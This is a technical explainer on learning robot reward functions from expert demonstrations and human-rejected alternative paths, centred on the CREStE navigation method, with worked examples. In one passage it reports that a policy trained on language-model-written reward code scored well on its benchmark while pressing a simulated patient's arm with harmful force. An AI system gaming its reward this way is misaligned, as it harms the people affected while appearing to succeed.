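# Learning robot rewards from rejected alternative paths, compared with pairwise preferences

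## Background: reward functions, demonstrations and human labels

Reward learning methods infer what people want a robot to do and express it as a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the robot might do. The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. The methods differ mainly in what people have to do. In some, a person performs the task. In others, a person compares two behaviours and picks the better one, which is the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a less common approach, a person views other paths that the robot could have taken in scenes where its plan looks wrong, and marks the unwanted ones. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi et al., 2025) took this approach with a robot that navigates city streets without a detailed map.

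### A delivery robot at the kerb

Suppose a small wheeled delivery robot is on a pavement, and its destination is directly across the street. Five metres to its left is a marked crossing with a kerb ramp at each end. People want the robot to go down one ramp, over the crossing and up the other ramp. But the shortest route is straight ahead, off the kerb and over open road.

A scene is the robot's situation, including what it senses, its starting point and its goal. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of positions or actions that takes the robot from start to goal. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action available in each state. Features are measurable properties of a path that might matter to someone, such as its length or the number of kerbs it goes over.

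In the simplest kind of reward function, each feature has a weight and the reward of a path is the weighted sum:

R(path) = w₁ × length + w₂ × metres of unmarked road + w₃ × kerb edges

Suppose the weights are −0.1 per metre of length, −0.5 per metre of road outside the crossing, and −3 per kerb edge. Four possible paths then score as follows.

| Path | Length | Unmarked road | Kerb edges | Reward |
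|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, crossing, ramp | 30 m | 0 m | 0 | −3 |
| Same route, drifting off the crossing | 30 m | 2 m | 0 | −4 |
| Over the crossing, but off the kerb beside the ramp | 30 m | 0 m | 1 | −6 |
| Straight ahead | 20 m | 8 m | 2 | −12 |

The wanted path scores highest only because the weights are right. With weights of −0.05 for unmarked road and −0.2 for a kerb edge, the straight path would score −2.8, higher than the path over the crossing, and a robot that maximises this reward would drive off the kerb.

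Many systems score each step and add up the scores, often with a discount that makes later steps count for less. Path planners tend to use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features. CREStE uses a neural network to score every small square of ground around the robot, so nobody has to list the features in advance.

### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

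An engineer could write the weights by hand, but people have often done this badly, even where the stakes are obvious. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. It compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one came from a racing game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory.

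Reward functions are hard to tune by hand, even for skilled practitioners. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, recruited 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, and had them tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Five saw the total reward their weights gave each of a set of example landings. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings. They made about 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points. The second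 group's extra help came from a person's comparisons, which a learning algorithm can use directly.

A hand-written reward also tends to fit only the situations its designer had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that meets a new type of terrain, where the reward that worked in training may produce behaviour nobody wanted. Such cases are common on streets. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that should keep clear of walls but may push through tall grass. A rule about obstacles written with only walls in mind would make the robot avoid the grass too.

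Language models can now write much of the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, looks at the result and revises the code. Such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmarks, but high scores did not always mean good behaviour. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even when a model writes the code, the standard of good behaviour has to come from people in some form.

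### Learning from demonstrations, and why it is ambiguous

The oldest source is a demonstration, a trajectory that a skilled person drove or performed, taken as an example of good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain this behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. IRL assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour was close to optimal under the reward it is trying to find.

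A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which all paths, including the demonstrated one, tie for best.

More plausible rewards cause more trouble in practice. Suppose an expert has driven the delivery robot for hours, always along straight concrete pavements. At least three rewards fit the recordings equally well: one for staying on concrete, one for avoiding kerbs and one for going straight. All three lead to the same path on the next pavement, but to different paths at the street. A robot rewarded for going straight drops off the kerb. One rewarded only for avoiding kerbs rolls down the ramp and then cuts diagonally across the road, because its reward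 doesn't favour the painted crossing. One rewarded for staying on concrete may not enter an asphalt road at all, or may treat a concrete road as another pavement. More hours of the same driving would not help to choose between these rewards.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best path unchanged. But demonstrations barely constrain the reward in places where a perfect demonstrator could go and never does. The only restriction is that leaving the demonstrated route must not earn more total reward than staying on it. For example, the open road could have a bonus if stepping down onto it had a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. The demonstrations would look the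 same, and the mistake would show only when the robot ended up on the road for some other reason.

Demonstrations would reveal much more of the reward if the demonstrator sometimes made mistakes, with bad ones rarer than mild ones, and if there were enough demonstrations to show how often every possible error occurs. But real datasets are finite, and careful operators don't drive robots off kerbs at a known rate. It is more practical to collect demonstrations in varied places. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed, for a standard model of a somewhat random expert, that demonstrations of one reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For the delivery robot, these environments would include streets, ramps, and both blocked and clear pavements.

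Street recordings do not naturally have that variety. Most of the demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues collected were straight paths, and they suspect this is why a network trained to copy the driver had trouble learning what makes the driver turn. That network learned actions rather than a reward, but learning a reward from the same demonstrations would face the same gap in the data.

People also give imperfect demonstrations. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists as reasons the difficulty of remote control, robots with many joints, and the limits of human attention and judgement. People also may not want a robot to behave as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

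### Demonstrating, rejecting and comparing

A person who cannot or should not drive every case can still judge paths. The three kinds of answer support different conclusions.

A demonstration carries a lot of information because it gives every step of a path. But it only shows what to do, so the learner has to guess which untried paths would have been wrong and why.

A rejected path is an alternative that the robot could have taken in the same scene but did not. The rejection ranks it below the demonstrated path. If the operator rejects the straight path off the kerb, a reward for going straight is no longer a good explanation of the operator's choices, because it would rank that path above the detour by the crossing. The operator can reject a path drawn over a recorded image, so the robot need not drive it. Rejections do not rank the rejected paths against each other, which matters when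 every available path is bad.

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two trajectories is better. This works for any two paths, good or bad, and requires no driving skill. However, Bıyık and colleagues note that one comparison yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. The judgement is also purely relative. Someone who prefers a path that crosses one kerb edge to a path that crosses two has not said that crossing one is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling their marked paths a more specific form of feedback than preferences, which can hold between any two trajectories.

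### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons an algorithm needs a model of how people choose, including how often they choose the worse option. Nearly all the work on robots and on language models uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers path A to path B to be

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

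where exp is the exponential function. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, a method for choosing both a scene and a pair of paths to compare, write it in the first form. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, a project with over a million comparisons of robot paths, use the second, an S-shaped logistic curve. The two are algebraically identical.

The chance that a person prefers one path to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first path scores 1 more, and 95% when it scores 3 more. In the table above, the wanted path scores 1 more than the path that drifts off the crossing, so the model predicts that about one person in four will pick the drifting path. The wanted path scores 3 more than the path off the kerb beside the ramp, which only about one person in twenty should pick. Some versions multiply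 the difference by a number that represents how reliable people's choices are. Setting this number to 2 raises the 73% to 88%.

In training, the people's answers are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives A a reward 3 higher than B's and the person chooses A, the penalty is about 0.05. If the person chooses B, the penalty is about 3.05, which strongly pushes the two rewards closer together or into the opposite order.

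If people always chose the better path, comparisons would show only the order of the paths, not how much better one is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate indicates the size of that gap, since a 73% majority means a smaller gap than a 95% majority. Skalse and colleagues proved that such noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones. The proof assumes unlimited answers and people who err exactly as the model states, and neither assumption holds for a robot's operators.

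### Active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) explains that an algorithm that picks its own data can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels, which helps when raw data are plentiful and labels are slow to produce. A common way to choose is by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function after an answer. This is H(w) − E[H(w | answer)], where H(w) is the uncertainty about the weights w before the question and the second term is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Another straight pavement would add almost no information, because "likes concrete", "avoids kerbs" and "goes straight" all predict the same answer, but a scene at the kerb would separate them. The person must also be able to answer the question. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning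 how fast to merge, where the passenger must say whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better. In theory the answer would halve the range of candidate speeds, but a passenger cannot tell the two apart, so the answer is nearly random.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers in this area call many alternative paths counterfactual, but they use the term in different ways. In CREStE, a counterfactual is a path that has the same scene, start and goal as the expert's path and that a person has marked as unwanted. Zhang and colleagues define such paths as alternate trajectories "that do not align with preferences", so their definition includes the judgment that the path is unwanted.

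Tung and colleagues use the word for a path that would be best if a guessed reward were true. Their algorithm draws several guesses from its current beliefs and computes the best path for each. On the delivery robot's street, the guess "goes straight" produces the path off the kerb, and "avoids kerbs" produces the diagonal over the road. Nobody has judged either path yet. The algorithm picks them because a choice between them would help show which guess is closer to the truth.

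In CHOP, a counterfactual is any alternative path in the same scene, whatever its quality. Seneviratne and colleagues collected these alternatives partly because the recorded path is not always the best one, and their annotators sometimes preferred an alternative to the path the human operator drove. A counterfactual in CHOP can therefore be the path the robot should learn to follow, while in CREStE it is always one to avoid.

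From here on, "alternative path" means any path the robot could have taken in a scene but did not. "Rejected path" means an alternative path that a person has marked as unwanted, which is how CREStE uses the term.

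## CREStE: choosing scenes and marking unwanted paths

CREStE drives a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot small enough for pavements, through streets, parks and campuses. The robot carries a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a mobile phone that gives its rough position. OpenStreetMap, a free online map, supplies waypoints about ten metres apart. These show roughly which way to go but not where the kerb ramps are, so the robot has to judge the ground using its sensors. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on three hours of skilled driving, though their project page gives 2.5 hours.

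### From camera image to scored ground

The system has two neural networks. A perception network with 25.5 million parameters turns a camera image and sparse lidar depth readings into a map seen from above. It estimates how far away each part of the image is and uses these distances to place what the camera sees on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each 10 centimetres wide. Further layers fill in ground that objects hide from the camera. Each cell ends up with 65 numbers. Of these, 32 describe fixed things such as surfaces and walls, 32 describe things that move, such as cars and pedestrians, and one gives the height of the ground.

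None of the 65 numbers stands for a named surface like "grass" or "kerb". Zhang and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the image features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They also trained it to give similar numbers to cells on the same object, using outlines from SAM 2, a model that separates an image into objects. Nobody had to label surfaces by hand. But the map alone doesn't show which differences between cells matter to a robot that should stay off the road.

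The reward network, which has about 0.5 million parameters, gives every map cell a score. It applies the same rule everywhere on the map and considers each cell's surroundings at several scales, so asphalt between painted stripes can score differently from asphalt in the middle of a road. When the robot is driving, its planner converts the scores to costs between 0 and 1 and compares 31 arcs in front of the robot. The planner gives the cost of the ground ten times the weight of the distance to the next waypoint.

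Zhang and colleagues freeze the perception network before training the smaller reward network, so a person's rejections change only the reward network. This makes retraining faster, since training the reward network took 2 hours on three Nvidia H100 processors, compared with 34 hours for the two stages of the perception network. It also limits what the rejections can correct. If the perception network gives pale asphalt and worn concrete the same numbers in the same surroundings, the reward network can't learn to score them differently, however much labelling people do.

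### The three phases

In Phase I, the reward network trains for 25 passes through the demonstrations alone. Recordings of driving on pavement leave the learned reward ambiguous, so the network might still score flat asphalt as highly as flat concrete.

Phase II looks for scenes where this reward leads to the wrong path. For every scene in the training data, the program plans a path from the demonstration's start to its goal and measures how far it strays from the path the expert drove. In a short version of the paper for the RSS workshop *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues identify the planner as Hybrid A*, which produces only paths that a wheeled vehicle can steer. On the street, a different planner drives the robot by picking from the 31 arcs. The robot can therefore still go wrong in a scene that passed the Phase II check, if none of the arcs follows the good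 path closely enough.

The measure is the Hausdorff distance. For each point on one path, find the nearest point on the other path and note how far away it is. The largest of these distances, after doing this in both directions, is the Hausdorff distance:

H(A, B) = max{ max over a in A of d(a, B), max over b in B of d(b, A) }

where d(a, B) is the distance from point a to the nearest point of path B. Suppose the delivery robot's plan goes straight over the road, while the expert used the crossing five metres to the left. The part of the expert's path on the crossing is five metres from the nearest point of the plan, and no other part of either path is farther from the other, so the Hausdorff distance is 5 metres. One large departure is enough to produce a high value, even if the two paths agree everywhere else. An average over the whole path would dilute it.

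Scenes where the distance exceeds a threshold go to a person, who sees a set of alternative paths and marks the unwanted ones.

Phase III trains the reward on both the demonstrations and the rejected paths, which lowers the scores of ground along the rejected paths relative to the demonstrated ones. The network starts from scratch and makes 50 passes through the data, so the Phase I reward is used only to find the scenes worth labelling. Phases II and III then repeat until the planned paths converge with the expert's.

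Zhang and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran. Their training schedule lists one run on demonstrations and one retraining with rejections, and the instructions they released with their code in June 2025 describe the same sequence. The published model may well come from a single round, in which case the results don't show whether repeating rounds, as the method is designed to do, improves it.

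### Making the alternative paths

The program makes ten alternatives for a scene by bending the expert's path. It picks three control points at regular intervals along that path, excluding the start and the goal, and shifts each by a random amount. The shifts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for five of the alternatives, and a mean of −1 for the other five, which pushes the two groups to opposite sides of the expert's path. A planner then finds a drivable path from the start through the three shifted points to the goal.

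Zhang and colleagues used Hybrid A* for this step too, but found that fitting a polynomial curve through the points improved the reward about as much. The curve was more reliable where the planner had trouble finding a drivable path between the points.

The shift has a mean of 1 rather than 0 because a mean of 0 would leave many control points almost where they started, and the person would be looking at near-copies of the demonstration. Pushing all three points the same way gives paths that curve clearly to the left or right and cover ground the expert avoided.

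The paper gives no unit for the shifts, but metres would suit a map with 10-centimetre cells. If the unit is metres, about two thirds of the shifts are between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and hardly any exceed 2.5 metres. Suppose the delivery robot's expert drove down the middle of a ramp 1.5 metres wide and then along the middle of a crossing 3 metres wide. A control point on the ramp would land off the ramp about seven times in ten, and one on the crossing would land outside the stripes about one time in six. The person would then see a mixture of good and bad paths, which the method needs. In an open square, all ten paths might be harmless, so the person would have nothing to reject.

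The scene was chosen because the robot mistakenly planned a straight path over the road, but that path would not be among the ten alternatives the person judges. The alternatives are made from the expert's path and lie within a metre or so of it, while the mistaken plan is five metres away. Retraining does work against the mistaken plan, because it favours the demonstrated path over whatever the current reward would choose, but that correction would happen without any labels.

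Staying close to the demonstration makes it easier to tell why a path was rejected. The scene, start and goal are fixed, so a rejection must be due to where the path goes. If an acceptable path stays on the ramp and an unacceptable one drops off the kerb half a metre away, comparing them narrows the cause to a small strip of ground. Two paths from different streets would differ in many other ways.

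Some kinds of mistake rarely or never appear among the alternatives. All ten paths end at the expert's goal, so none stops halfway or turns back. Few paths weave, because the three points normally move to the same side. And because each scene shows a single moment, the person can't reject a path because someone will step into it two seconds later. Zhang and colleagues list reasoning about moving objects as future work.

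### Marking the paths

The labelling tool shows the view from the robot's front camera and an overhead picture of the ground with the ten paths drawn on it. The overhead picture combines several recent camera images, since one image would leave gaps. The person marks each path "optimal" or "suboptimal" in a list beside the pictures. Optimal paths appear in green and suboptimal ones in red. In the example from the March 2025 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, five of the ten paths are red. The tool is titled "Trajectory Ranking Tool" there, although the person sorts the paths into two groups rather than ranking them.

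"Optimal" is also stronger than the task requires. A green path only has to avoid anything the person would object to. Five green paths in one scene needn't be equally good, and nobody has judged any of them to be as good as the expert's.

The person marks unwanted paths using a fixed set of criteria, which include driving on undesirable terrain, dropping off a kerb, hitting an object and veering off a crossing. Zhang and colleagues divide these into behaviour nobody would want, such as driving into obstacles or onto the road, and the operator's softer preferences, such as avoiding certain surfaces or keeping away from sharp kerb edges. Both kinds get the same red label, whether the path clips a wall or crosses some grass.

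A mark also applies to the whole path. If a path follows the crossing for six metres and leaves it for one, the person rejects all seven metres without marking which one was bad. The bad ground has to be identified during training, from features that rejected paths share across many scenes and that demonstrated paths lack.

Retraining does not use the green marks directly. The reward learns from demonstrations, rejected paths and the paths it currently favours, so marking a path as acceptable only keeps it off the list of rejections. This makes the work quick, because the person only has to spot bad paths, but it discards the judgement that the other paths are acceptable. An acceptable path a metre to the left of the expert's, for example, is evidence that the ground there is fine, and training could have used it to avoid scoring that ground too low.

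### How many scenes, and who labelled them

The accounts of the labelling differ in detail between versions.

| Version | Test for choosing a scene | Rejected paths per scene | Scenes labelled | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, March 2025 | Learned and expert behaviour "diverge"; no measure given | 1 to 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Paper, June 2025 | Hausdorff distance above a threshold | 1 to 5 | 3% of training data | About 2 hours, one person |
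| Workshop version, June 2025 | Hausdorff distance above a threshold | 2 to 3 | 600, or 3% of all frames | About 2 hours |

The figures are compatible if most scenes had two or three rejections and a few had one, four or five. No version gives the threshold's value, and neither do the instructions for the released code. Anyone who repeats the work has to choose a threshold, which determines how many scenes a person sees.

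According to the workshop figures, the person marked between 1,200 and 1,800 paths as unwanted. Two hours for 600 scenes, each showing ten paths, allows about 12 seconds per scene. That is plausibly enough time to spot a path that runs off a kerb, but it leaves little time to judge close cases, such as how near a path may come to a wall.

If 600 frames are 3% of the data, the full set has about 20,000. Spread evenly over three hours, that is nearly two frames per second, so at walking pace neighbouring frames are less than a metre apart. Several of the 600 scenes could therefore show the same kerb from slightly different positions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many separate places the labels cover, which would show their variety better than the number of frames does.

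The paper also leaves unclear whether the 3% includes every scene above the threshold. If it does, paths planned with the Phase I reward already stayed close to the expert's in 97% of frames, which is possible given how much of the driving was in a straight line. Otherwise, a person or a program chose among those scenes, and the paper gives no rule for that choice.

One person did all the labelling, and the paper doesn't identify them or mention a second person who could check the marks. This hardly matters for collisions and kerbs, because most people would agree about those, but the reward reflects one person's taste on grass and distance from a wall. A company with many robots might want that consistency, but it would first have to decide whose taste to use.

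Zhang and colleagues call human labelling a potential bottleneck and suggest that models combining vision and language could generate the rejections automatically. Two hours of labelling isn't much for one robot in one city, but labelling would become a bottleneck if each new city, robot or operator needed its own round. Automatic rejections would remove that work, though someone would still have to check that the model rejected the same paths the operator would.

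### What choosing by error can find

CREStE chooses scenes by their planning error, measured as the distance between the planned path and the demonstrated one. CRED, the method of Tung and colleagues, chooses questions that distinguish between competing guesses about the reward. CREStE can't do this because it has only one reward network, which gives each cell a single score and no estimate of how reliable that score is.

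Choosing scenes by error is sensible for a network of half a million parameters, because comparing two paths takes far less computation than keeping track of many plausible versions of the network. It also concentrates labels where they are likely to change the robot's behaviour. Most of the recorded driving is straight, so if the 600 frames were drawn at random, many labels would go to straight stretches of pavement that the robot already handles.

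It is unknown how much better choosing scenes by divergence works than choosing them at random. Zhang and colleagues compared CREStE with a version that had no rejected paths, which can show whether rejections are useful. They didn't compare it with a version that had the same number of rejected paths from randomly chosen scenes.

The rule probably misses some useful scenes, because a plan can match the demonstration for the wrong reason. Suppose the expert drives straight along a pavement beside a road, and the current reward scores both surfaces equally. The shortest path to the goal is straight ahead, so the plan matches the demonstration, the Hausdorff distance is close to zero, and nobody reviews the scene. Yet some of the alternatives would have run off the pavement into the road, and rejecting them would have trained the reward to score the pavement above the road. The error shows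 up only in a scene where the road offers a shorter route than the one the expert took.

Distance is also a poor measure of harm. A plan that goes off the kerb just beside the ramp may be only half a metre from the expert's path. On a wide pavement, a plan that passes a lamp post on the other side may be two metres from the expert's path and just as good. With a threshold of one metre, the person would be shown the lamp post scene but not the kerb scene. Lowering the threshold to include the kerb scene would add many more harmless scenes, each taking the person some time to review.

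The rule depends on an expert demonstration in every scene. The expert's path sets the start and goal for the plan, serves as the standard for judging it, and is used to create the alternatives. The loop therefore can't use a recording in which the robot drove itself, even if the robot plainly went wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that suboptimal paths allow a "data flywheel", in which people add rejections to existing expert recordings without driving the robot again. A new place still needs an expert to drive through it once. A supervisor who takes over and steers the robot around a problem would produce a suitable demonstration where the problem occurred, though Zhang and colleagues don't describe collecting data that way.

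The standard is also unreliable when the expert makes a mistake. If the operator cut a corner over some grass and the planned path stayed on the pavement, the distance between the two paths would be large, and the scene would count as an error by the robot. The person could reject alternatives that crossed even more grass, but the procedure has no step for rejecting the demonstration itself, so training would still treat the shortcut as good driving.

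The loop also cannot cover situations missing from the recordings. If no expert drove past roadworks, no scene will contain a trench with a plank across it, and the person will never get to reject the path beside the plank. If the robot later meets such a trench, the reward network will still score the ground around it by extending what it learned about other edges and surfaces. Those scores may be right, because the perception network draws on models trained on far more data than three hours of pavement driving, but the loop does not test them. It stops when planned paths agree with demonstrated ones in the training scenes, and the network has already trained on those demonstrations. Agreement there can mean that the reward captures what the operator wants, or only that it fits the streets where the operator drove.

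## CREStE: turning marked paths into a reward function

After labelling, each chosen scene has the path the expert drove and a few paths that a person rejected. Training turns these into a reward for every cell of the map by comparing the reward from the expert's path with the reward from the rejected paths and from the robot's current policy. Zhang and colleagues call this method counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning.

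### Visits and returns

The comparison needs a record of where each path goes. For a policy, this record is the visitation distribution:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ × P(the robot is in cell s and makes move a at step t)

Each move takes the robot to one of the eight neighbouring cells. The discount factor γ is below 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. CREStE uses γ = 0.99, so a cell reached after 50 moves counts about 60% as much as the starting cell. A single recorded path also has a visitation distribution, with zeros for the cells it misses.

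The expected return J is the reward for each cell and move, weighted by how often the robot makes that move there:

J = sum over s and a of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a)

This makes it easy to compute the expected return when the robot chooses between paths at random. If the delivery robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between the crossing and the open road, its expected return is the average of the two paths' returns.

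The expert's visits come from the recording, and the rejected visits come from the person's marks. The policy's visits change whenever the reward does, so the program keeps recalculating them. It does this with a value iteration network, a neural-network version of a standard planning method called value iteration. The method starts with each cell's reward as its value, then repeatedly updates that value to the reward plus the discounted value of the best neighbouring cell. High-reward cells therefore raise the value of the cells that lead to them. On the street, the planner with 31 arcs drives the robot instead of this network.

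### From a ranking to an objective

The derivation assumes that the expert's path earns at least as much reward as any other path in the scene. This is a stronger assumption than the person's marks support, because it applies not only to the rejected paths but also to the paths the person found acceptable and any path the policy might produce later. A later section covers evidence against it.

If the assumption holds, the expert's return is at least as high as the return from a rejected path and at least as high as the policy's. Because returns mix by simple averaging, it is also at least as high as any mixture of the two:

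J(expert) ≥ α J(rejected) + (1 − α) J(policy), for any α from 0 to 1

The number α is the weight on the rejected paths. Zhang and colleagues put this ranking into the Bradley-Terry model, as if someone had compared the expert's path with the mixture and preferred the expert's:

P(expert over mixture) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(J(expert) − α J(rejected) − (1 − α) J(policy)))]

In the full version of the method, training would use the value of α that makes this probability lowest in each scene, and adjust the reward to raise it. Zhang and colleagues found this hard to do across many scenes and made two simplifications. They fixed α at one value for all scenes, and they dropped the logistic curve, so that training directly maximises the difference inside it. The result is

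min over policies, max over rewards: J(expert) − [α J(rejected) + (1 − α) J(policy)]

Training adjusts the reward network to increase this quantity. The policy then adapts to the new reward, which raises J(policy) and reduces the quantity again.

Both 2025 versions of the paper attach α to the policy in the intermediate equations. This report uses α as the weight on rejected paths, as in the final equation. The difference in notation has no effect at the published setting of 0.5. Both versions also say that training "maximizes" an expression it should minimise.

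Zhang and colleagues present the fixed α as a mild approximation. Besides saving computation, fixing α above 0 ensures that the rejected paths always count. The alternative, using the worst α for the expert, puts all the weight on whichever is higher, J(rejected) or J(policy). A policy that is optimal for the current reward earns at least as much as any rejected path, because it could have followed that path itself. The worst α would then always be 0, and the rejected paths would drop out of the objective. A real policy is only approximately optimal, so the rejected paths might still matter occasionally under the worst α.

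### A worked example

Suppose the reward is an undiscounted weighted sum of two features, metres on pavement and metres on road. The expert and the current policy both drive 10 metres on pavement, written (10, 0). A person has rejected a path that follows the pavement for 4 metres and then the road for 6, written (4, 6).

With a weighted sum, the direction in which training moves the two weights is the expert's features minus the mixture's features. With α = 0, the mixture contains only the policy:

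(10, 0) − (10, 0) = (0, 0)

Nothing changes. The policy already drives where the expert drives, so the weight for road keeps whatever value it had, even a high one. With α = 0.5, the mixture is half the rejected path and half the policy:

(10, 0) − [0.5 × (4, 6) + 0.5 × (10, 0)] = (10, 0) − (7, 3) = (3, −3)

Now the update raises the reward for pavement and lowers it for road. If both weights start at 1 per metre, the expert's path and the rejected path both score 10. Applying a tenth of this update changes the weights to 1.3 for pavement and 0.7 for road. The expert's path then scores 13 and the rejected path scores 9.4.

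The rejected path's 4 metres of pavement also count against pavement, although nobody objected to them. If that stretch ran beside the expert's line, training lowers the scores of good pavement cells. Pavement still gains overall because the reward network applies the same rule to similar ground everywhere, and the expert's path covered more metres of it than the rejected path did. Training can therefore find the bad part of a path even when the person has marked only the whole path.

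It can also penalize the wrong ground. Suppose the path crossed 2 metres of gravel on its way to the road, and the operator doesn't mind gravel. Gravel would lose reward along with the road, and would regain it only if an expert drove on gravel in another scene or if similar ground had a good score.

### Alpha at 0 and at 1

Zhang and colleagues point out that the objective reduces to an older method at each extreme value of α. At α = 0, it becomes J(expert) − J(policy), which is apprenticeship learning from demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm starts with a random policy and adds up the features that policy collects. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy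 found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds with a policy that does almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward. This holds even if the expert isn't perfect. But the algorithm need not find that reward, and the guarantee applies to the environment where the expert was driving. In the worked example, the policy's features match the expert's from the start, so the algorithm would stop immediately. The robot would do as well as the expert on that pavement, but we wouldn't know how it valued the road.

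At α = 1, the policy term drops out and the objective becomes J(expert) − J(rejected). Zhang and colleagues connect this to T-REX, a method of learning from rankings alone. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave T-REX recordings ordered from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward that gives better recordings a higher total, then trains a policy. In simulated running tasks, it drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips from as few as nine ranked recordings. A single ranked pair is enough to rule out a reward that is zero everywhere.

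T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations without assuming that any of them is optimal. Brown and colleagues argue that most inverse reinforcement learning limits the robot to about the demonstrator's level, because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. A ranking can show what counts as an improvement. On several video games and simulated movement tasks, policies trained on T-REX's rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration, although in the running tasks the rankings came from the true score rather than from people. CREStE lacks this advantage because it always ranks the expert's path highest. It also compares rejected paths only with the expert's, whereas T-REX can learn from a comparison between two bad demonstrations.

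Each extreme overlooks some mistakes. Suppose the current policy in the worked example cuts across 8 metres of lawn instead of following the pavement.

| | Pavement (m) | Road (m) | Lawn (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's path | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected path | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Current policy | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Update with α = 0 | +10 | 0 | −8 |
| Update with α = 0.5 | +8 | −3 | −4 |
| Update with α = 1 | +6 | −6 | 0 |

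With α = 0, training leaves the road's score unchanged because neither the expert nor the policy goes there. With α = 1, no rejected path crosses the lawn, so its score stays the same and the robot keeps cutting across it. At 0.5, training lowers both scores. An intermediate α matters in CREStE because the alternatives stay within about a metre of the expert's path, while the policy can go wrong much farther away.

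Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 in Phase I, when they have no rejected paths, and to 0.5 in Phase III. They found training stable for a range of α values but don't list the ones they tried. They also don't explain how Phase III treats the 97% of scenes that have no rejected paths. The natural choice for those scenes is α = 0. If every scene then counts equally, rejected paths make up about 1.5% of the total weight set against the expert. Rejected paths could still have a large effect, because the updates from ordinary scenes shrink to zero as the policy comes to match the expert.

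The combination of demonstrations and rankings comes from *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022). Two of its four authors had worked on T-REX, and Sikchi later worked on CREStE. The paper treats learning as a game in which the reward has to satisfy a list of rankings and the policy has to maximise the reward. The game is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning if the list contains only "expert above current policy", and T-REX if it contains only rankings between recordings.

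Sikchi and colleagues tested the combination on two simulated tasks, opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen with a robotic hand. Methods that learned only from watching an expert failed at both, as did T-REX with 10, 20 or 50 rankings. A learner that watched the expert and also had ten ranked recordings solved both. This is good evidence that the two sources complement each other, but weaker evidence for CREStE. The rankings came from the tasks' true reward, and much of the difficulty lay in finding any successful movement by trial and error, which a planner with a map of the ground in front of it doesn't have to do.

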